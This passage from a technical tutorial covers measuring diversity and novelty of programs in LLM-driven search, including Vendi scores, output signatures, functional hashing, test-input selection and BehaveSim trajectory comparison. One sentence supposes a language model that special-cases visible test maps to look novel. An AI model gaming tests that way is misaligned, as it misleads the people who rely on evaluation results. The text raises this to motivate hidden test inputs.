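where an eigenvalue of 0 contributes nothing. Each eigenvalue is roughly the share of the collection that lies along one independent direction.

| Three programs | Eigenvalues of $K/3$ | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| Two identical, the third with similarity 0 to both | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1.89 |
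| Every pair at similarity 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.00 |
| Every pair at similarity 0.95 | 0.97, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.18 |

Exact copies don't inflate this score. Two programs at similarity 0 score 2.00, and adding a copy of one of them lowers the score to 1.89, whereas the QD-score rises whenever a copy fills an empty cell. But the narrow band of similarities compresses the score. A hundred programs with every pair at 0.95 score only 1.53, whether they are padded copies of one program or a hundred different approaches to one task. The score is therefore more useful for comparing archives for the same task than as a literal count.

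Pham, Doan and Huynh (2025), in *HSEvo*, propose two other indices, which they use to compare search systems. Both start by removing comments, putting the code in a common style and embedding it. For the Shannon–Wiener diversity index, each program joins a cluster if its similarity to every member is at least a threshold $\alpha$, and otherwise starts a new one. If cluster $i$ holds a share $p_i$ of the programs, the index is

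$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Ten programs in clusters of five, three and two score 1.03. If the threshold $\alpha$ is so low that all ten fall into one cluster, the score is 0, and if it is so high that each program forms its own cluster, the score is 2.30. The choice of $\alpha$ matters as much here as the threshold does in a novelty filter.

The cumulative diversity index needs no threshold. It connects all the programs in a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest total length that joins every point. The formula is the same as before, except that $p_i$ is now the length of link $i$ divided by the total length. Using only these shares has an odd effect:

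| Archive | Links in the tree | Index | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five near-copies | four of 0.05 | 1.39 | 0.20 |
| The same plus another near-copy | five of 0.05 | 1.61 | 0.25 |
| The same five plus a very different program | four of 0.05, one of 0.80 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Adding another near-copy raises the index, while adding a very different program cuts it almost in half. Multiplying every distance by ten would not change the index, so it measures how many programs there are and how evenly they are spaced, not how far apart they are. The total length of the tree ranks these three archives more sensibly, although it also grows a little with every near-copy.

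## Comparing programs by their outputs

Comparing two programs' outputs on the same inputs makes names, padding and the choice of loop irrelevant. But it can only detect differences that show up with the chosen inputs.

### The output signature and its distances

For a fixed list of test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the output signature of a program $p$ is the list of its answers:

$$S(p) = (p(x_1),\, p(x_2),\, \dots,\, p(x_n))$$

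Researchers compare signatures in three main ways:

| Distance | Definition |
|---|---|
| Equal or not | 0 if $S(p) = S(q)$, otherwise 1 |
| Share of inputs | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i [p(x_i) \neq q(x_i)]$ |
| Numerical | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \delta(p(x_i), q(x_i))$, where $\delta$ measures how far apart two answers are |

The right $\delta$ depends on the task. City numbers are only labels, so subtracting one from another would be meaningless. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, compared round trips by the links between neighboring cities. Their distance is 1 minus the share of links that two trips have in common, which makes a trip and its reverse identical. Applied to the seven route programs on instances 1 and 2, the three distances are:

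| Pair | Equal or not | Share of inputs | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of base, renamed, padded, restructured | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Base and farthest | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Base and outward | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Base and tail-swapped | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Farthest and outward | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Farthest and tail-swapped | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Outward and tail-swapped | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The zeros in the first row don't depend on the choice of inputs, because a behavior-preserving rewrite matches the original on every input. Any third program is therefore equally far from the original and the rewrite. Both claims hold as long as runs are deterministic and the signature leaves out running time. None of the text or tree distances groups all four of these programs together.

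The distance between base and outward comes entirely from instance 2. With instance 1 alone, all three distances would be zero.

Tail-swapped measures as far from the base as farthest does, although it should be much closer. This is partly because the maps are tiny. Four cities allow only three round trips, and any two of these share half their links. On a map with $m$ cities, swapping the last two cities replaces two of the $m$ links, so the distance is $2/m$, or 0.04 for 50 cities. The link distance therefore ranks tail-swapped sensibly on large maps, but the share of inputs stays at 1.00 at any map size.

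A badly chosen $\delta$ can reverse the ranking. For the bin-packing problem, where a program scores the open bins and each item goes into the bin with the highest score, Zhang and colleagues ran programs on a fixed set of made-up situations and averaged the cosine distance between the lists of scores. Suppose three programs score the same three bins as follows:

| Program | Scores | Chosen bin | Cosine distance to P |
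|---|---|---|---|
| P | 11, 12, 13 | third | 0 |
| Q | 1, 2, 3 | third | 0.051 |
| R | 11, 13, 12 | second | 0.002 |

Q always makes the same choice as P here and R doesn't, yet Q is about 20 times as far from P as R is. Comparing the chosen bins would avoid this.

### Merging programs with equal outputs

Genetic programming, which evolves programs by recombining and mutating them at random, has used output signatures for years. *Reducing Antagonism between Behavioral Diversity and Fitness in Semantic Genetic Programming* (Szubert, Kodali and colleagues, 2016) follows a common convention of calling the vector of a program's outputs its semantics. If the task is to fit a formula to data, the correct outputs also form a vector, and the program's error is the distance between the two vectors. Earlier methods for keeping a population's behavior varied mostly just excluded children whose outputs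 equaled those of their parents.

In program synthesis, where the goal is to find a program that matches a few examples, merging by equal outputs shrinks the list of candidates. Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction*, had a language model write 32 programs for each task, ran them all on the available inputs and counted the different signatures:

| Way of writing the 32 programs | Text-editing tasks | Python tasks |
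|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling from one prompt | 4.32 | 3.29 |
| Listing distinct algorithms in words first, then coding each | 6.65 | 7.20 |

With plain sampling, around nine in ten programs repeated the behavior of another. Asking first for distinct algorithms raised the number of behaviors by half on the text tasks and more than doubled it on the Python tasks. But these tasks have one right answer per input, so at most one behavior per task can be fully correct, and the extra behaviors are mostly different mistakes. They were still useful to Lee and colleagues, because a wider range of attempts made it more likely that at least one was right.

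Merging also discards how often each behavior occurred. Lee and colleagues studied text-editing tasks with both correct and incorrect candidates. A program drawn at random from those that passed the one given example was correct on 66.6% of tasks, compared with 37.6% for a signature drawn at random after merging. Correct programs tend to agree with each other, while wrong ones fail in many ways. An archive that merges duplicates could keep a count for each signature with almost no overhead.

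### AutoML-Zero's equivalence check

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, evolved complete machine-learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. Many random mutations had no effect, such as adding an instruction whose result nothing reads. To avoid training and testing the same algorithm again and again, they checked each new one first:

1. Train the algorithm for 10 steps and validate it on 10 examples, using the same data every time.
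2. Cut off the last digits of the 20 resulting predictions and hash them into a single number, the fingerprint.
3. Look up the fingerprint in a table that holds up to 100,000 earlier ones with their accuracies.
4. If it is there, reuse the stored accuracy. Otherwise, evaluate the algorithm in full and store the result.

The check made the search four times as fast. In a comparison with 30 runs per setting, adding it raised the mean accuracy of the best algorithm from 0.707 to 0.724. The share of runs that beat a simple neural network rose from 0% to 13%, though that figure is uncertain with so few runs.

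Real and colleagues kept the duplicates in the population. Two algorithms that behave alike now may behave differently after the next mutation, so keeping both preserves some variety. A novelty filter that rejects every program with a known signature loses that variety and saves no more evaluation time than reusing the earlier score would.

Gillard, Jonany and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning*, extended the check to other kinds of search, including ones over network designs. In every experiment they plotted, more than half of the candidates repeated an earlier one, and the speed gains were between twofold and tenfold. If a full evaluation takes $N_T$ training steps, a fingerprint uses $N_E$ examples with each of $N_S$ random seeds, and a share $h$ of candidates are repeats, the average cost per candidate is

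$$N_E N_S + (1 - h)\,N_T$$

instead of $N_T$. With 10 examples, 3 seeds, 10,000 training steps and 60% repeats, this is 30 + 4,000 = 4,030 steps, which makes the search about 2.5 times as fast.

Exact repeats are probably rarer when a language model writes the changes, since it seldom adds an instruction at random. The check can still save time overall. In the search that Poudel and colleagues timed, evaluating a copy took at least six minutes, so if even 10% of candidates were repeats, skipping them would save an average of over half a minute per candidate. Running a program on a few small inputs often takes much less than that.

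### Why novelty can pull against accuracy

Szubert and colleagues studied searches that reward both low error and unusual outputs. Their first novelty score was the usual mean distance to the $k$ nearest neighbors, using Euclidean distance between output vectors. The two goals conflict because, as programs become more accurate, their outputs get closer to the correct ones and therefore to each other.

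Their alternative compares the directions in which programs are wrong. If $t$ is the vector of correct outputs, the residual of a program is $r(p) = t - S(p)$, and its angular novelty is the mean angle between its residual and those of its $k$ nearest neighbors:

$$\rho(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \arccos \frac{r(p) \cdot r(\mu_i)}{\lVert r(p)\rVert\,\lVert r(\mu_i)\rVert}$$

For example, suppose the correct outputs on two inputs are (5, 5), and two programs both halve their error:

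| | Program A | Program B | Error of each | Distance between them | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (5, 9) | (9, 5) | 4 | 5.66 | 90° |
| After | (5, 7) | (7, 5) | 2 | 2.83 | 90° |

The improvement halves the Euclidean distance but leaves the angle unchanged, so angular novelty doesn't penalize it.

Large angles are also useful when a search combines programs. Before the improvement, averaging the outputs of A and B gives (7, 7), with an error of 2.83. If B had returned (5, 1) instead, its error would still have been 4, but the angle would have been 180° and the average would have matched the target, (5, 5).

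Szubert and colleagues tested both scores on five problems that each required a formula in one variable, with 100 runs per setting. They used two kinds of crossover, the operation that combines two parent programs. The standard kind swaps random pieces of code. The geometric kind picks replacement pieces whose outputs lie roughly halfway between those of the pieces they replace. These are the median errors on the training data for one problem, a polynomial of degree four:

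| Search rewards | Standard crossover | Geometric crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Low error only | 0.071 | 0.011 |
| Low error and Euclidean novelty | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| Low error and angular novelty | 0.019 | 0.005 |

With standard crossover, both kinds of novelty reduced the training error on all five problems. With geometric crossover, Euclidean novelty increased it on four of the five, while angular novelty reduced it on all of them. Szubert and colleagues suggest that standard crossover makes the search deceptive, so that moving away from the target sometimes helps, whereas geometric crossover makes the path to the target smooth and any detour a waste. (On fresh test data Euclidean novelty did somewhat better, with lower error than the plain search on three of the five problems.)

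In the most successful runs, Euclidean diversity started high and fell as the search settled on a promising region. With geometric crossover, populations that were still widely spread in the last generation tended to have higher errors.

Angular novelty requires the correct outputs, which seriously limits its use in program search. These outputs are available when fitting a formula to data, but someone searching for a better routing or packing program doesn't know the best answer for every input. The conflict between novelty and performance may well arise in program search too. Zhang and colleagues studied searches guided by 15 language models and found that the average novelty of a model's candidates did not predict its final result.

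### How many inputs are enough

Suppose two programs give different answers on a share $p$ of all inputs. A random input fails to show the difference with probability $1 - p$, so $n$ independent random inputs all miss it with probability

$$(1 - p)^n$$

To keep this below 0.05, $n$ has to be greater than $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1 - p)$, which is roughly $3/p$ when $p$ is small.

| Share of inputs that differ | Missed with 10 inputs | Missed with 100 inputs | Inputs needed for a chance below 0.05 |
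|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | almost never | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | almost never | 29 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 2,995 |

A handful of random inputs is therefore enough to tell apart programs that usually disagree, but not to detect a rare special case.

Comparing a new program with a whole archive takes more inputs than comparing it with one program, but not proportionally more. If it differs from each of 1,000 archived programs on 1% of inputs, the chance of missing at least one of these differences is at most $1{,}000 \times 0.99^n$. Getting this bound below 0.05 takes 986 inputs, a little over three times as many as for a single pair.

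The formula assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs that matter, because $p$ depends on the distribution. If every test map has all its cities on one side of the start, base and outward never differ and $p$ is 0. If the distances are random decimals, $p$ is close to 0 for `<` and `<=` in the restructured program, because exact ties almost never occur. More random maps of the same kind would not help in either case.

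Weak test suites can miss many differences in behavior between programs. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, came with an average of 9.6 tests per problem. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) built EvalPlus, a tool that raised the average to 764.1. When they retested programs from 26 language models, the measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%. Each program that passed the old tests but failed the new ones differed from the reference solution in a way the old tests had missed.

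One of these programs was supposed to return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. It sorted them correctly but then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. On the original tests, the elements happened to come out in the right order. Using `[6, 8, 1]` for both lists exposed the mistake.

### Choosing the inputs

A few well-chosen inputs can replace hundreds of random ones. Liu and colleagues cut their tests to an average of 16.1 per problem and still caught nearly as many wrong programs. They used a greedy method to choose a small set of tests that together covered the same branches of the code, exposed the same artificial bugs and rejected the same wrong programs from other models.

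Boundary cases are good inputs to start with. *AutoCode* (2025), a system for writing programming problems, generates tests by enumerating all small inputs, adding large random and extreme ones, and then designing inputs on which common greedy algorithms fail. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) also prompts for degenerate structures, such as inputs whose elements are all equal.

A map with a single city distinguishes two of the route programs, base and tail-swapped. Base returns just the start, while tail-swapped crashes because there is no second-to-last city. Small maps alone would not be enough to distinguish base from outward, which always agree when there are three cities or fewer, because both go first to the city nearest the start and then have at most one left.

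**Inputs that split the candidates** can be chosen from a large pool. Lee and colleagues pick the input that makes the largest group of agreeing candidates as small as possible, which guarantees the most eliminations whichever answer is right. In one task, programs had to extract the country from a conference listing. All the candidates returned "Belgium" for the example, but a listing with "Corvallis, OR, USA" split them because some returned "OR".

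The same rule works for an archive. Instance 1 leaves base and outward together, and instance 2 leaves outward and tail-swapped together. A map with cities at -2, 0, 1, 3 and 7 separates all four behaviors at once:

| Program | Route from 0 |
|---|---|
| Base, renamed, padded, restructured | 0, 1, 3, 7, -2 |
| Outward | 0, 1, -2, 3, 7 |
| Tail-swapped | 0, 1, 3, -2, 7 |
| Farthest | 0, 7, -2, 3, 1 |

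Inputs chosen to expose differences between programs make the share-of-inputs distance harder to interpret. If a user picks ten inputs because two programs disagree on them, the distance is 1.00, even if the programs agree on 99.9% of ordinary inputs. It makes sense to use selected inputs to decide whether programs differ at all, and random ones to estimate how much they differ.

Inputs also have to be legal. Suppose a distance in the table is missing and Python stores it as `nan`, "not a number". NumPy's `argmin` picks the first such entry as the smallest, while the loop in the restructured program usually skips it, so two equivalent programs would appear to differ. Liu and colleagues filter out illegal inputs by adding explicit conditions to each problem, and *CodeContests+* (2025) describes a separate program that checks every generated input. *CodeContests+* also fixes the random seeds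 of its input generators, so the same command always produces the same tests. An archive needs repeatable tests too, since signatures are only comparable if every program ran on the same inputs.

Adding inputs later can split groups of programs that had equal signatures but can never merge groups that differed. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) similarly notes that adding tests can only reduce the number of wrong programs that pass. Added tests reduced that number for 120 of 257 problems. But every program stored in an archive has to be run on each new input.

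Some inputs should stay hidden from the language model. A model given the test maps in its prompt could write a program that returns an odd route on those maps and the base route everywhere else. If two programs differ on the visible maps but agree on a few hundred hidden ones, one of them probably treats the visible maps as special cases.

### When all correct programs look the same

On a task with one right answer per input, all correct programs have the same signature. An archive that keeps one program per signature would therefore keep only one of insertion sort, bubble sort and mergesort. Once it holds a correct program, any other program must give a wrong answer on at least one input to be novel.

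Tasks with many acceptable answers are less affected by this problem, but it can still occur on easy inputs. If a map is so small that most programs find the shortest route, most signatures will match. Test maps should therefore be large enough that good programs return different routes.

Shypula and colleagues used signatures to study how tuning on human preferences affects the variety of a model's programs. They avoided the problem by leaving the task open. Their 108 prompts give the input format and ask for a function that processes the input, but don't specify what to compute. A program counts as valid only if it returns an answer on every test input without an error. They point out that tests that miss a rare difference would only understate diversity, which they consider tolerable in a study of models. A novelty filter that made the same error would discard a new program.

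The way a distance handles invalid programs can distort the result. Shypula and colleagues' pairwise distance is 0 for two invalid programs or two valid programs with equal signatures, and 1 for any other pair, such as a valid program and an invalid one. Suppose five of ten programs are valid and identical, and the other five crash. Then 25 of the 45 pairs have a distance of 1 and the mean is 0.56, although the set contains only one working behavior. Their other measure divides the number of distinct valid signatures by the number of programs. It gives 1/10 = 0.10, which describes this set better.

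### Differences that mean nothing

Random choices are the most obvious source of behavioral false novelty. Suppose a program picks some cities at random, and two runs agree on any one map with probability 0.9. On 20 maps, the two signatures match with probability $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$, so an exact copy would look new about 88% of the time. Gillard and colleagues reset the random-number generator to the same seed before each run, and typically repeated this with about three seeds in case one was unlucky. This makes exact copies match, but a rewrite that draws one extra random number still gets different values from then on. A user can also run each program several times and count only differences larger than those between a program's own runs.

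Rounding errors can make equivalent programs return slightly different decimals. In Python, `0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1` gives 0.6. Cutting off the last digits before hashing removes most of these differences, but not all. For example, 0.2999999 and 0.3000001 become 0.2 and 0.3 when cut to one decimal. Rounding instead only moves the boundary, in this case from 0.3 to 0.25. If two values differ by an error $e$ and the hash uses steps of width $w$, a boundary falls between them with probability about $e/w$. For 1,000 outputs with errors of $10^{-12}$ and steps of $10^{-6}$, the chance of at least one mismatch is about 0.001, which is acceptable.

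Steps that are too wide cause missed novelty instead. Gillard and colleagues tested this on a collection of about 400,000 network designs by varying how many binary digits of each number the hash kept:

| Digits kept | Average number of designs per hash |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,292 |
| 4 | 17 |
| 8 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 1.003 |

The search performed worse only when the hash was very imprecise. Users can still check their own settings by evaluating some of the apparent repeats in full and comparing the scores with the stored ones.

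The signature needs to record all crashes with the same marker. Python's error messages often include variable names, so storing the message would make a crashing program look new after a variable was renamed. Timeouts are harder to handle because they bring running time back into the comparison. The restructured program is slower than the base on large maps and could exceed a time limit that the base meets. A program close to the limit may finish on one run and time out on the next. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* treats a generated input as too demanding if many correct solutions time out on it, and the same rule would suit the inputs used for a signature.

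Arbitrary changes to the output are the most serious problem, because they are real differences that more careful measurement can't remove. Tail-swapped, for example, swaps the last two cities of the base route for no reason. On a map with 50 cities, a model could write 48 such programs, each swapping a different pair of neighboring cities after the start. All 48 have different signatures, so a search that only checks whether signatures are equal would accept them all. The link distance places these programs close together, with each only 0.04 from the base and at most 0.08 from any other.

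A program that shuffles the cities with a fixed seed is worse. Two random round trips through 50 cities share about 4% of their links on average, so each new seed produces a program at a distance of about 0.96 from all the others. These routes pass a validity check because they visit every city once, but a minimum score would exclude most of them, since random routes are usually far longer than good ones. The minimum should be low enough to keep promising early attempts. In the circle-packing example, admitting programs within 20% of the best score would keep the spiral, which scores 2.30, when the best score is 2.50.

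A minimum score can't distinguish tail-swapped from outward, because they tie on both instances. Recording intermediate outputs would distinguish them even on instance 2, where their final routes are identical. After two moves on that instance, tail-swapped has gone to 1 and 3, like the base, while outward has gone to 1 and -2. A list of such partial routes is a solution trajectory, and comparing trajectories covers how a program runs as well as what it returns.

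## Comparing programs by how they run

A system can record many things besides partial routes while a program runs. Most are easier to collect because they require no knowledge of the task, but they often change when someone rewrites the code without changing the algorithm.

### What a system can record

| Record | What it reveals | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Lines covered | code that never runs on the test inputs | ignores order and values |
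| Function calls | which library routines the program relies on | changes if a loop replaces a call |
| Variable values | every step of the computation | long and full of helper variables |
| Time, memory and threads | how much work the program does | padding can raise all three |
| Intermediate solutions | how the program gets to its answer | someone has to define them |

Unlike standard forms, line coverage shows which code never runs on the test inputs, such as a special routine for large maps, so the comparison can leave that code out. Coverage doesn't help with the padded route program, whose useless lines run in every round, and it doesn't separate base from farthest, since both run all their lines. A record of calls separates those two because one calls `argmin` and the other `argmax`, but it makes the restructured program look new because that program calls neither function.

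Sohail and Ali (2025), in *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity*, show that useless code can easily distort comparisons of time and memory use. For example, a function that checks whether $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$ gives the same answer if a line is added to compute the factorials of $a$ and $b$, but it uses much more time and memory. They recommend removing dead code first and then comparing how memory use grows with input size. If a program needs 10, 20 and 40 megabytes on three inputs of increasing size, its growth ratios are 2 and 2. A padded copy that needs 30, 60 and 120 megabytes has the same ratios. Comparing ratios cancels the effect of padding only if the padding grows at the same rate as the rest of the program, and the factorial computation does not.

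Growth rates are also a coarse measure, because different algorithms can share the same rate. The running time of all seven route programs, for example, grows with the square of the number of cities. A difference in growth rate is still good evidence that two algorithms differ.

Finer memory records can reveal copying even when the code is heavily disguised. *JSidentify-V2* (2025) describes a plagiarism detector for small games that compares what they hold in memory as they run. Its similarity scores for copies stayed above 95% after dead-code injection and other changes to the source. It still worked when the code was encrypted, while tools that compare the code itself found almost no similarity.

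### Why full traces repeat the false novelty of the code

A full execution trace lists every change to every variable. These are the changes that five of the route programs make in their first round on instance 1, with the cities numbered 0 to 3 from left to right:

| Program | Changes in the first round |
|---|---|
| Base | `i=0`, `left=[2,3]`, `path=[0,1]` |
| Renamed | `j=0`, `todo=[2,3]`, `tour=[0,1]` |
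| Padded | `i=0`, `total=1`, `left=[2,3]`, `path=[0,1]` |
| Restructured | `best=0`, `i=1`, `i=2`, `left=[2,3]`, `path=[0,1]` |
| Farthest | `i=2`, `left=[1,2]`, `path=[0,3]` |

Neither the renamed program's trace nor the farthest program's shares any entries with the base program's, so counting shared entries doesn't distinguish a copy from a real change. Using uniform names solves this problem for the renamed program. The padded program's trace still has one extra entry for every three real ones, so its edit distance from the base program's trace is about 0.25, which is about the same as the distance between the two programs' texts.

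The restructured program does far worse, because its trace includes every value of the loop counter. On a map with 50 cities, the base program makes three changes in each of 49 rounds, or 147 in all. The restructured program makes at least that many, plus 1,176 changes to the loop counter. The edit distance between the traces is therefore at least 1,176/1,323 = 0.89, while the distance between their texts is only 0.38.

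Some trace entries differ even between two runs of the same program. *PCodeTrans* (2026) describes a system that turns decompiled code back into working source code and checks each function against the original by comparing traces. The system first masks memory addresses, timestamps and randomized orders, then matches the traces by input and call depth and lines up the points where both reach the same breakpoint. Two independently written route programs have no shared breakpoints, so an archive would need another way to align their traces.

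Tracing a program by interrupting it after every line can also make it run many times slower, enough to exceed the evaluator's time limit.

Zhang and Lu compared full traces with BLEU and with embeddings, but programs with similar code were still mostly rated as similar. They attribute this to the many variable changes that have little to do with solving the problem. Their method, BehaveSim, keeps only the intermediate solutions.

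### How BehaveSim works

BehaveSim, which Zhang and Lu presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is meant for algorithms that improve or extend a solution step by step. The solution trajectory of such an algorithm on one problem instance is the sequence

$$\mathcal{T} = (x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T)$$

where $x_t$ is the solution after step $t$. It may be complete but poor, like a first guess in numerical optimization, or partial, like the first three cities of a route.

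Comparing trajectories requires a distance between individual solutions. For orderings and other lists of labels, BehaveSim divides the edit distance by the largest possible edit distance for the problem. For vectors of numbers, it divides the Euclidean distance by an upper bound, such as the width of the search space. Both distances run from 0 to 1.

Dynamic time warping then aligns the two trajectories. It pairs every solution in one with at least one solution in the other, keeps both in order, and looks for the pairing with the smallest total distance. A solution can have several partners, so a program that stays at the same solution for a few steps pays nothing for the delay. For trajectories $x_1 \dots x_m$ and $y_1 \dots y_n$, let $C(i,j)$ be the lowest cost of aligning the first $i$ solutions of one with the first $j$ of the other. Then

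$$C(i,j) = d(x_i, y_j) + \min \begin{cases} C(i-1,\,j) \\ C(i,\,j-1) \\ C(i-1,\,j-1) \end{cases}$$

starting from $C(1,1) = d(x_1, y_1)$ and ignoring terms outside the table. The similarity of the two trajectories is

$$\mathrm{Sim}(X,Y) = 1 - \frac{C(m,n)}{\min(m,n)}$$

Finally, BehaveSim averages over problem instances $I$ and starting points $s$:

$$\mathrm{BehaveSim}(A_1, A_2) = \mathbb{E}_I\, \mathbb{E}_s \big[\mathrm{Sim}(\mathcal{T}(A_1, I, s),\, \mathcal{T}(A_2, I, s))\big]$$

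In practice, the average covers a small sample. For the traveling salesman problem, Zhang and Lu used five maps of 50 cities. Adding more starting cities on the same map doesn't replace adding more maps. On instance 1, for example, base and outward choose the same route from each of the four starting cities.

### Base against farthest, step by step

On instance 1, let A, B, C and D stand for the cities at 0, 1, 3 and 7. The base program builds A, AB, ABC, ABCD, and farthest builds A, AD, ADB, ADBC. These are the edit distances between their partial routes:

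| | A | AD | ADB | ADBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **AB** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **ABC** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **ABCD** | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Applying the recurrence gives the warping costs:

| | A | AD | ADB | ADBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| **AB** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **ABC** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **ABCD** | 6 | 5 | 6 | **5** |

For example, the entry for AB and ADB is their edit distance, 1, plus the smallest of the neighboring costs 1, 1 and 3. The total cost is 5. Dividing it by 4 (the largest edit distance between two routes of four cities) and again by 4 (the length of the trajectories) gives a distance of 5/16 ≈ 0.31 and a similarity of 0.69.

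The two opposite rules have a similarity of 0.69, which is close to the minimum here because all routes begin at the same city and short partial routes can't differ by many edits. When both programs build a route of $m$ cities one at a time, the distance can't exceed $(m-1)/2m$, which is 0.375 for four cities and 0.49 for 50. A threshold from another task, where distances can reach 1, would therefore be too strict here.

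The distances from the base on both instances are:

| Program | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed, padded, restructured | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Farthest | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Outward | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Tail-swapped | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

These values treat the exchange at the end of tail-swapped as a fifth step. BehaveSim is the first measure so far that gives all three copies a distance of zero and places tail-swapped well below farthest, even on maps this small. With 50 cities, the exchange would add only $2/50^2 = 0.0008$. Outward ranks below tail-swapped on average only because it matches the base on instance 1.

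### When a trajectory adds nothing to the output

If a program only appends cities, its final route already contains every partial route, as ABCD contains AB. The trajectory then adds no information to the output, and BehaveSim becomes another distance between outputs, with more weight on early differences. For example, swapping B and C in ABCD gives a warping distance of 5, while swapping C and D gives 3.

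This applies to Zhang and Lu's own routing task, where the language model writes only a function that picks the next city, and a fixed loop builds the route. Writing tail-swapped in that form would require extra bookkeeping. The restriction does make the calculation faster, because the table used to compute the edit distance between two final routes already contains the distances between all their partial routes.

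Trajectories add information beyond the final output when a program revises earlier decisions, as sorting and local search do. On instance 2, for example, the trajectories of outward and tail-swapped are 0.13 apart, although their final routes match.

### What counts as a step

Someone has to decide what an intermediate solution is, and the choice can change the result a lot. When insertion sort and bubble sort put 4 3 2 1 in order, a recorder could save the list after each round or after each swap of neighbors. (This version of insertion sort moves items by swapping.)

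| Saved after each | Insertion sort | Bubble sort | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round | 4321, 3421, 2341, 1234 | 4321, 3214, 2134, 1234 | 0.25 |
| Swap | 4321, 3421, 3241, 2341, 2314, 2134, 1234 | 4321, 3421, 3241, 3214, 2314, 2134, 1234 | 0.11 |

Saving every swap more than halves the distance, because only one of the seven lists differs.

A program that produces its answer in one step has a trajectory with only one entry. For example, outward could be rewritten as a single line that sorts all cities by their distance from the start. Its trajectory on instance 1 would be just ABCD, which has to be paired with all four partial routes of the original outward. The warping cost is 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6. Dividing by 4 for the edit distance and by 1 for the shorter trajectory gives a distance of 1.50 and a similarity of −0.50. The two versions of outward would be nearly five times as far apart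 as base and farthest, even though they use the same rule and produce the same output. Zhang and Lu exclude such one-step programs from the method's scope, but a language model may well write one during a search.

Idle steps can have the same effect. Suppose a program builds the base route on instance 1, swaps the last two cities and swaps them back, and repeats this swapping nine more times. It returns the base route, but each detour through ABDC adds 2 to the warping cost, so the distance is 20/16 = 1.25. Dividing by the number of pairs in the alignment instead of the shorter length would keep distances below 1, but the padded program would still be about 0.21 from the original. Recording a solution only when it beats the best so far would remove this padding, but it would also hide detours that are a deliberate part of a good local search.

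Programs that run the same steps in a different order are harder to judge. Two programs that multiply matrices can compute every cell in the same way, but one fills in the result row by row and the other column by column. BehaveSim gives one such pair a similarity of only 0.32. That difference matters when tuning the program for speed, because the order affects how quickly a processor can fetch the numbers, but it shouldn't count as novelty in a search for a new way to multiply matrices.

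### Shorter trajectories, random choices and other distances

Long trajectories take time to compare because the warping table has one entry for every pair of solutions. To save time, BehaveSim can cut off the end of each trajectory or keep only one solution every few steps. In Zhang and Lu's tests, cutting up to 30% had little effect. For pairs of different algorithms with equal results, cutting half raised the average similarity from 0.46 to 0.64, and the sparsest sampling raised it to 0.74. Even a light cut can hide a difference between programs. For example, removing the last fifth of tail-swapped's trajectory on instance 1 removes the exchange, which is its only difference from the base.

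For random algorithms, Zhang and Lu suggest either fixing the random seed, as Gillard and colleagues do, or sampling many possible next solutions at each step and comparing their distributions. Sampling takes more computation, but a single seed may happen to make two algorithms look unusually similar. Zhang and Lu's starting program for circle packing contains an instruction to set every random seed to 2025.

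Dynamic time warping isn't the only way to compare trajectories. Zhang and Lu tried three others on eight optimization methods:

- the mean distance between solutions at the same step
- an edit distance for sequences of numbers
- the cosine similarity between the directions of corresponding moves

On one test function, the three measures based on position (the first two and time warping) all placed the conjugate gradient method closer to a version of Nelder–Mead, which moves a simplex of points around, than to Newton-CG, a related method that also uses curvature. The measure based on direction placed it closer to Newton-CG. Across all the pairs, the position measures ranked similarities in much the same way, while the direction measure often disagreed. Comparing positions therefore suits a user who cares where an algorithm searches, while comparing directions may suit one who cares how it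 chooses its next move.

For base and farthest on instance 1, comparing solutions at the same step gives (0 + 1 + 2 + 2)/16 = 0.31, which equals the time-warping distance. Time warping matters more when two programs do similar things at different speeds.

### Behavior descriptors chosen by hand

A behavior descriptor is a short list of numbers that summarize a run. The user chooses in advance which quantities to measure, and these often serve as the axes of a MAP-Elites grid.

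Kumar and colleagues compare Core War programs by two features, the number of processes and the amount of memory covered. Renaming a label changes neither feature, and both are relevant to strategy because an opponent must stop every process to win. In the archives from their main experiment, the strongest programs started many processes and touched little memory. Among programs with few processes, those that covered more memory did better.

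The grid uses a logarithmic scale. Core War's memory typically has 8,000 cells, so ten intervals of equal width would put every program that touches up to 800 addresses in one row. A logarithmic scale can separate programs that touch 10 addresses from those that touch 100. *AgenticEvolve* describes grids with equal intervals, which suit features whose values are spread evenly.

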